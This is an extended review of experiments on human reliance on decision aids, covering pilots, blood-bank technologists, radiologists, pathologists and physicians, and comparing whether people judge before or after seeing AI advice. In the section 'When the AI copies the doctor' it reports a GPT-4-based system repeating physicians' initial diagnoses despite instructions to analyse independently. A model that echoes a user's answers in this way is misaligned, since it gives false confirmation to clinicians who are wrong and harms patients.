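Aviation researchers later tested how much it matters who proposes first. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 pilots from eight major airlines to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool, trained them on that version, and had them think aloud through the same four cases.

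In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The on-request version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version did all of this and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

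The sketching version came closest to a critiquing system because the computer responded to the pilot's own proposal. But it gave only figures and would not have warned a pilot who forgot to check the winds.

The researchers chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program handled it badly. It treated weather forecasts as certain. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. A western route was better because the storms could easily grow and merge in a Texas summer.

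| Version of the tool | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That is strong wording for a difference of four pilots to one. If the design had no effect, and five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route either way, random assignment would split the five at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. The table is better evidence of how pilots came to accept a bad plan than of how often they do.

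Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out alternatives to its suggestion in detail, more than in either other group. Several drew up the western route, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the suggested eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast for it was wrong. They had treated the eastern route as the default and held the western route to a test they never applied to the eastern one. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

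Layton and colleagues therefore consider the label "overreliance" too shallow to guide designers. For example, telling pilots to consider alternatives would have done little to help those who had already considered one and rejected it for a poor reason.

Proposing first does not guarantee a good plan either. The one pilot who chose the eastern route without any suggestion planned one leg at a time, always picking the next point that looked farther from the storm, and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

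### Did the suggestion change what pilots looked at?

The version of the tool that pilots used had a small effect on which screens they opened. The difference was clearest in the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All ten pilots with the sketching version displayed the jet routes, the established airways that connect navigation points, compared with nine with the on-request version and five with the automatic one. The sketching pilots needed the jet routes to draw anything, so their use of the display is little evidence that they were more curious. In the other cases, the groups did not clearly differ in which weather displays and maps they consulted.

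The suggestion had more effect on what pilots thought about while looking. In the Portland case, every pilot planned a route north of the storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its suggestion, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. The think-aloud recordings help explain why. A pilot drawing the route had to choose where to go after one navigation point, so he zoomed in on that part of the map. He then saw how close the direct leg came to the forecast storm and began to wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

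Both northern routes were reasonable, so the pilots who sketched routes gained nothing from being cautious in this case. But the same question about the forecast was the key one on the way to San Antonio. Layton and colleagues report that in both cases, pilots who saw the automatic suggestion reasoned less, or not at all, about the forecast's uncertainty.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, add evidence from 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights, to that from 30 pilots. They conclude that seeing a suggestion early in their own evaluation can influence how people assess the situation and compare solutions. They call a program brittle if it can fail in situations its designers did not foresee. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but an early suggestion weakens that safeguard if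 the person stops considering what the program left out.

This also limits what an employer can learn from activity logs. In the San Antonio case, an auditor reading the logs would probably have rated the pilots with the automatic version the most diligent of the three groups, because they opened roughly the same displays as the others and explored more alternatives.

### What the suggestions were worth

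When the computer's route was good, pilots who had to sketch their own did worse. In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could go north of the storm with a tailwind or south of it with a headwind. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots using the other versions, 19 went north. In the San Antonio case, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

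A rough calculation shows why withholding suggestions can be sensible when the computer is unreliable and wasteful when it is reliable. If the Oakland case is typical of flights with good suggestions and the San Antonio case of flights with poor ones, withholding suggestions adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 minutes of delay to an average good flight and prevents 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 bad choices on an average poor one. When one suggestion in 100 is poor, this adds about 18 hours of delay for each bad choice prevented. When one in ten is poor, it adds about an hour and a half. These figures only illustrate the tradeoff, because the sample is far too small to rely on them.

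Layton and colleagues propose a compromise in which the computer would find the best route north of a storm and the best route south of it, and the pilot would compare them. This would help the pilot search for routes and give them a reason to look closely at the weather. Layton and colleagues warn that pilots might fixate on the suggested routes and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all the suggestions are poor.

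### A test with blood samples

A critiquing program could have warned the pilots heading south about the wind. An experiment in blood banking tested whether such comments reduce errors. Some patients carry antibodies that would attack donated red cells, so a technologist may have to identify these antibodies before a transfusion. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with samples of red cells whose surface markers are known, sees which samples react, and rules out the antibodies that don't fit the pattern. The technologist can easily rule one out too soon, for example because a second antibody hides its effect.

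In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared medical technologists who used a critiquing expert system with technologists who had no decision support. Across four test cases, the group with the critiquing system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005). Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, but the p-value does not measure how many errors the system prevented.

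The result is good evidence that a critique can help trained people with a question that has a right answer. It doesn't show that a critique works better than a recommendation, because the comparison group had no help. A program that named the antibody at the start might have reduced errors just as much, at least on cases it could handle. To test whether it matters that the technologist goes first, researchers would need a third group that saw the same program's answer before starting.

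Such a comparison would be most informative on cases that the program gets wrong, like the flight to San Antonio. When a recommending system is wrong, everyone who uses it sees a wrong answer. When a critiquing system misses an error, the technologist is about as well off as someone working alone, provided they don't take the lack of criticism as approval. A critiquing system can also flag a correct answer as wrong and lead the technologist to abandon it, but the technologist at least has their own reasons to weigh against the criticism.

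### When a critique does not help

A critique saves very little work, because the anaesthetist has to draw up a complete plan before ATTENDING can comment on it. This is reasonable for one anaesthetic or one flight diversion, but few employers would accept it for hundreds of small choices a day, since they bought the system to save time.

Comments may also irritate experts, particularly when they have departed from usual practice on purpose. In the fourth flight-planning case, the route north of a storm near Dallas was slightly shorter, but the storm was moving north-east. A third of the pilots went south to be safe, which took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. A program that flagged the extra fuel would have repeated what they already knew. If it did so often, they would probably stop reading its comments, including the rare one about something they had missed. Some people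 might instead learn to write plans that avoid comments but aren't necessarily better.

The hardest problem for these systems is that some people cannot produce a first proposal worth criticizing. Even a professional pilot sketching a route to San Antonio made six attempts before settling on one. A newcomer might have nothing to enter, or might enter a guess and then anchor on it. Cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps such as a required first answer, have the same drawback. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Recommendations* that these steps leave people without support while they form their own judgment.

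Zhang and colleagues tried a way to help earlier without supplying the answer. In their study, 32 professional pilots faced a series of emergencies and had to choose another airport in each. One version of the system recommended up to three airports once the emergency had begun. Another gave "continuous support" by marking possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the normal part of the flight, without recommending any. A third combined the two, and a baseline version had no AI.

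Continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system covered. When combined with recommendations, it also led to faster decisions, perhaps because the pilots already knew the airports when the recommendations appeared. The researchers caution that this way of reasoning can still be disrupted. But the results suggest that designers can offer early help without giving an early answer.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a pathology tool, designed by Lindvall and colleagues, that takes pathologists to regions of an image that may contain a tumour without showing how the model classified them. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis, but the tool strongly influences what evidence they see. Its designers set it to flag too many regions rather than too few, so that a pathologist who finds no tumour in them can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The diagnosis therefore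 depends on that setting, because the pathologist may never look at a tumour in an unmarked region.

### Critiques from language models

ATTENDING relied on rules that someone had to write for anaesthesia and that were useless for anything else. A language model can comment on a draft in almost any field, which makes critiquing much easier to offer but also makes the results from the 1990s harder to apply. A rule-based program comments only where it has a rule, whereas a language model can produce comments on any draft, whether or not the draft needs them. It can also easily add a rewritten version, which puts the person back to accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

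The 2026 trial with analysts offers some evidence on this, although its agent was not a critiquing tool. Analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up when the agent disagreed. A critique helps when it leads a technologist to correct a wrong diagnosis, but those analysts had made no error. A fair test of a language model that critiques drafts would therefore include some drafts with planted mistakes and others with sound but debatable choices, and would count how often people fix the mistakes and abandon the choices.

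## Doctors who judge the case before or after the AI

Working out a complete anaesthetic plan for a program to criticize takes time. Judging the case first takes less extra time for a radiologist, who has to form an opinion of the image anyway. The software can display its findings with the image, or withhold them until the radiologist has recorded a reading, which the radiologist can then change. Researchers have compared these two orders directly, which the flight-planning and blood-bank experiments did not do.

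The first commercial programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms were meant to be used only after the radiologist had read the images. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of them, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, for use after an initial reading. The radiologist then looked again at the marked spots, but was not supposed to drop a finding because the program had left it unmarked. This made sense because the program missed some cancers. Its marks were also nearly all false alarms, since very few women who attend screening have cancer. If radiologists followed the rule, such a "second reader" could only add to the cancers they found, though it took extra time and led to some unnecessary follow-up. But a radiologist who knows that the marks are coming may search less carefully in the first reading.

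### A direct test with veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Everyone read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's findings with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then revealed the AI's findings and could change their answers. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle next to those that scored 60% or more. The researchers counted as correct the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier.

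| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right (clear-cut findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Second opinions wanted on reported findings that the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
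| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The top row makes the effect look smaller than it was. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so radiologists and AI agreed most of the time by reporting nothing. The red triangles allow a sharper comparison. A finding with a score of 59% is almost as likely to be real as one with 60%, but only the latter got a triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing that line made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if they saw the AI's output from the start, and 11 points more likely if they had answered first. The radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed an answer, so the triangles can't explain much of their 11 points. The difference between the two groups, about 13 points, is a rough measure of the triangle's effect on radiologists who saw it with the image.

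On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, having them judge the case before seeing the AI's output lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If *p* is the share of findings that the AI gets right, the two orders are equally accurate when 2 × *p* = 4 × (1 − *p*), or when the AI is right two times out of three. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so showing its output immediately would add about 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4 = 1.6 points of accuracy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance with 19 people, but the direction makes sense. A clinic that wants as many correct reports as possible should show a good AI's findings at once. If a clinic employs radiologists mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, showing the findings at once would mean they catch 62 of every 100 mistakes instead of 66.

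The effect also depended on how urgent the finding was. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, radiologists in both groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

### What happened to the disagreements

The eight radiologists who answered first gave 10,560 provisional answers and changed 70 of them. They changed only about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people avoid the effort of reopening a finished analysis. Many of these radiologists also spent little time on the AI's output. They felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individuals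 varied so much that a modest delay could have gone unnoticed.

A stubborn reviewer isn't necessarily a problem if someone else settles disagreements, as the senior colleague did in the invented hiring example. The veterinary radiologists could also ask for a colleague's opinion, but those who had answered first asked less often. Based on the rounded percentages, a radiologist who saw the AI's output immediately would have reported about 82 findings that the AI had not flagged and wanted a second opinion on nine of them. One who answered first would have reported about 94 and wanted a second opinion on six. For urgent findings that the AI had not flagged, radiologists who saw its output immediately wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who answered first. Some radiologists never asked, so a few people may account for much of the difference.

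Seeing a conflicting AI answer while still deciding apparently made radiologists doubt themselves, which is useful if the doubt leads them to consult a colleague. A clinic that asks for a provisional answer before showing the AI's could get the same benefit by automatically sending important disagreements to another radiologist. For clinics that show the AI's answer first, Fogliato and colleagues similarly propose that a radiologist who contradicts a high-confidence AI answer on an urgent finding should have to write down a reason or get a second reader.

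The test differed a good deal from ordinary practice. The radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Experienced doctors were once expected to ignore bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

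| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. We can't tell how many they would have got wrong alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. If the correct suggestions raised the scores in the middle column, part of the gap comes from losing that help, and only the rest is harm from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Readers had just seen it get ten out of ten right, but a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably not keep their trust for long.

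Very experienced readers did much better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings when working alone, but in only 23.3% with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings. But some of the false marks were on harmless variations in anatomy, which a specialist will have seen many times. Experience may protect people from the particular mistakes they have learned to recognize, and help less when they have to choose between two neighbouring categories for a mammogram.

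Unlike a false mark, a missing mark gives a doctor nothing to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly failed to mark a cancer. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This is direct evidence of the less careful search that the older study of computer-aided detection could only suggest. The 1998 rule for mammography software guards against this mistake if radiologists do a full search before they turn the marks on.

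### How far pathologists moved towards the AI

The studies with planted mistakes measure the damage that wrong advice does, but most advice from a working system is neither perfect nor absurd. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model with realistic errors. It asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Genetic tests of a tumour need a sample with enough tumour cells, and the study took 25% as the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. The experts first estimated alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with the AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

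The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51). That is more than people usually move towards human advisers, and about right if the person and the AI are equally good, independent judges.

Rosbach and colleagues separated good advice from bad, because an average weight of 0.51 doesn't show whether the experts relied on the AI at the right times. The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 in their final estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. They were therefore fairly good at telling the difference, but they also moved towards advice that made their answers worse.

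A change in an expert's estimate affects the patient only if it crosses the 25% line. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the line to the wrong side, matching the AI's advice. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the advice. These changes of side did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates improved on average. Both can be true because a large improvement may not cross the line, while a small error may. If the true figure is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% removes most of the error without affecting any decision. If the true figure is 26%, moving from 27% to 23% adds only two points of error but wrongly rules out the test.

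Some of this movement may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, give different answers anyway. The researchers' version of the weight of advice ignores the direction of the change:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and ends on 30%, the usual formula gives −0.5 because the expert moved away from the advice. This formula gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if the expert had moved toward it. A regression that avoids this problem put the AI's weight at 0.44 and the expert's first estimate at 0.55, so the AI's influence was still strong. But an expert who badly misjudged an image the first time would probably do better on a second look without any help, and so land closer to any good advice. Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without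 the AI too. A group that did both rounds without it would have shown how many to expect.

The countdown raised the mean weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but the resulting answers were further from the truth with it (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4). Experts who had more years in the job or had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A hospital therefore can't take a pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted estimate as a sign that the pathologist reached it independently.

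### Language models as a first or second opinion

Unlike an image classifier, which gives a number or a coloured triangle, a language model can list possible diagnoses, give reasons for each and argue about them. Whether the doctor or the AI goes first might therefore matter more or less than it does with X-rays. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They worked through up to six written cases in an hour using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

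In one group, the physicians pasted the case into the system, read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the other group, the physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare the two sets of diagnoses and criticize each one. The physicians then had to revise or confirm their answers.

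Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it can't show that order makes no difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points). Seeing the AI first should help if the AI is better than the physicians and people follow it more when it goes first.

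The 75% comes from the initial answers of the physicians who later consulted the AI. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes whatever they would have gained just by looking at the case again.

These physicians were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of them gave the system only the required input, and all 14 still changed something. So people who record an answer first can still be open to advice. Perhaps a reasoned criticism of one's own diagnosis is harder to ignore than a red triangle, or perhaps it helped that the physicians had to choose explicitly between revising and confirming. In an earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified language model, physicians did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues attribute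 the difference to their more collaborative design, though their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Physicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's answer averaged 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, which was statistically significant.

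### When the AI copies the doctor

In the trial, the physician's answers seemed to influence the AI's, a problem that an image classifier doesn't have. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the message it received. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

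The physicians had formed their opinions independently, but the AI's list partly repeated them. This is worst for a physician who is wrong, because they see their mistaken diagnosis on the list and take it as confirmation. The copying is also a reason for caution in comparing the two orders, because the physician's diagnoses could influence the AI's list only when the AI came second. Everett and colleagues did not measure how much the copying affected the scores. The overlap doesn't show that the AI left out the correct diagnosis to make room for the physician's, since its list had five places and the physician had named only three.

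This looks fairly easy to fix. A hospital could send the model only the case, save its answer, and then send it what the physician wrote. The software would enforce this order, so the hospital wouldn't have to rely on an instruction that the model might not follow.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Unlike Everett and colleagues, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the AI's advice in their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

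Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained one. If all the harm fell on those three, scores on them dropped by about 28 points. If it also fell only on the 70% of physicians who consulted ChatGPT, their scores on those cases dropped by about 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who noticed one error might have started to distrust good advice too.

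However, the trial had no comparison group without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice was worse for physicians than sound advice, but not that it was worse than no advice. The American physicians in the other trial averaged 75% on their own, close to the 73.3% here, though the two groups and settings were quite different.

The trial is strong evidence against relying on a training course and the freedom to ignore the AI. A further experiment could combine the two trials by planting errors in the AI's advice and having half of the physicians answer before they see it. The veterinary results suggest that answering first would help physicians resist the errors, but that they would also miss out on some good advice in the other cases.

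### Assigning each case to the doctor or the AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found reasons to doubt the assumption behind both orders, that the doctor and the AI should each contribute to every case. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged the answers against the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

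The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but showing radiologists these predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve diagnoses. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

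Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so the radiologists were counting some of the same evidence twice. Double counting can make their judgments worse, but underweighting alone would not, since a person who moves part of the way towards good evidence still ends up better off.

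In an invented example, one in ten patients like this one has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, which raises the odds to 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. The AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If that evidence is new, the radiologist should multiply the odds by nine again, to 81 to 9, or 90%. If the AI has merely detected the same shadow, the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the evidence as new but gives it half weight multiplies by three, the square root of nine, and arrives at 27 to 9, or 75%. If the AI detected only the same shadow, it has still influenced this radiologist too much, despite the discount.

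Recording an answer first doesn't cure this mistake. A radiologist can write down 50%, see the AI's prediction, and revise to 75%. What they need to know is how much of the AI's evidence they have already used, and a probability on a screen doesn't tell them. A language model that names the shadow as its reason might, which is one possible explanation of why Everett's physicians gained from AI and these radiologists did not. (The physicians also had more to gain, with an AI that outscored them by 12 points.)

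Agarwal and colleagues then asked which arrangement would give the best diagnoses for the cost of the radiologists' time. They concluded that cases should be assigned based on the AI's prediction, with most going either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see that prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more should if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence properly.

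Under this arrangement, a radiologist who receives a case never sees the AI's answer, so it cannot anchor their judgment or lead them to reopen a finished analysis. But no person judges the remaining cases. That may be acceptable if the judgment was reserved for a person only to catch mistakes and the AI makes few on the cases it decides alone, but not if a patient is entitled to a doctor who can answer for the diagnosis. The FDA has so far mostly approved tools that support a clinician's decision rather than make it alone, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

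The division also depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI assigns cases without it. If the image looks normal but the history would alarm any doctor, a confident AI would keep the case and no doctor would read the history. A hospital could look for such mistakes by sending a random sample of the AI's cases to radiologists who don't know its results.

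## Experiments that hide, delay or ration the AI's answer

Software can hold back an AI's answer by having people answer first, making them wait, or showing it only if they ask. These methods are called cognitive forcing functions, and the idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Most participants in these experiments were ordinary people doing unfamiliar tasks, so they had less knowledge to rely on than a radiologist has.

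### The carbohydrate experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten, so a random guess would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time.

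The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. In a quarter of the photographs, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient with few carbohydrates. A careful participant could catch this because the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and the main carbohydrate source was missing.

The researchers recruited 260 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the results of 199. Most of those excluded had kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant used two of the designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. Some questions came with no AI. Two ordinary designs immediately showed the AI's suggestions, with estimates of how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste, and one of them also showed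 the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs offered the same suggestions and explanations. In the first, participants had to answer before seeing them and could then revise. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds, and in the third, they had to click a button.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
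| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Holding back the AI's answer reduced overreliance, the share of bad suggestions people followed, from 64% to 48%. People still did much worse on the questions with bad suggestions than people who had no AI. When the researchers also counted the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

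Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also lost some of the benefit of good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its answer at once, 67% if the software held it back, and 40% if they had no AI. Holding back the answer therefore gained 19 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and cost about 5 on questions it got right. If *e* is the AI's error rate, holding back its answer improves accuracy when

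19 × *e* > 5 × (1 − *e*)

or when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the same design would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The calculation is rough, and people might behave differently with a more reliable AI, but it shows how a successful forcing function can make decisions worse.

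The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This is weak evidence against the theory that people need to commit to an answer, since a 30-second wait may work about as well. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to form a hypothesis while they waited. But the data for each design were limited, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Who disliked the forcing designs, and who gained

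Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Individual ratings showed a clearer pattern, with people catching more of the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system less and found the task harder.

Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off because designs that make people think require effort, which people tend to avoid. That is plausible, but some of people's dislike of these designs could come from noticing the AI's mistakes. Someone who sees the AI suggest taking the lettuce out of a plate of pasta has good reason to trust it less. If so, some of the dislike shows that the design is working, and a company that chooses between designs by surveying its users will tend to pick the one that best hides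 the AI's mistakes.

The researchers also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the first increase was statistically significant, so Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions may mostly help people who already do well.

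The gap is much smaller for the first choice alone. Forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring group and from 9% to 26% in the other. It seems to have helped both groups notice the mistake, but the high-scoring group, who enjoy mental effort, were better at working out the rest of the answer. Their liking for the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing, while the other group's did not fall. If a company made the forcing step optional, the people who benefit most from it might be more likely to turn it off.

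### Forcing functions for plans and drafts

This experiment predates current language models. Its AI made only one kind of mistake and gave its reasons as a few numbers, whereas people now use AI to write whole plans and documents.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), mostly at IBM, tested forcing functions on written answers. Each of 34 people answered eight questions from employees on subjects such as parental leave and travel policy, using a company document and an AI's draft. Half of the drafts contained plausible claims that the document did not support. Some participants had to write their own answer before seeing the draft, some had to read the document first, and others saw highlighting on the parts of the document that resembled the draft. Each participant answered half of the questions without the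 forcing function.

The forcing functions improved the answers overall, but they did not significantly reduce the harm from bad drafts. Some people who had written a correct answer added the AI's text to the end of it, even when the two conflicted. An employee who asks how long their leave lasts could then receive a reply that gives 26 weeks in one sentence and 13 in the next. People can't combine answers this way when they choose an ingredient or estimate a number, because they have to give just one. The study was small, and its AI was much weaker than current models, but the problem doesn't depend on a weak AI. Software that asks people for a first draft and then shows the AI's beside it makes it easy to keep both.

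Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of forcing function. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

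People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who considered what might fail. But they did not differ significantly on this measure from people who clicked "Proceed", and a forcing function is useful only if it works better than having none. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, complicates the result further. In that analysis, the odds of judging the plans accurately were 0.45 times as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who clicked "Proceed".

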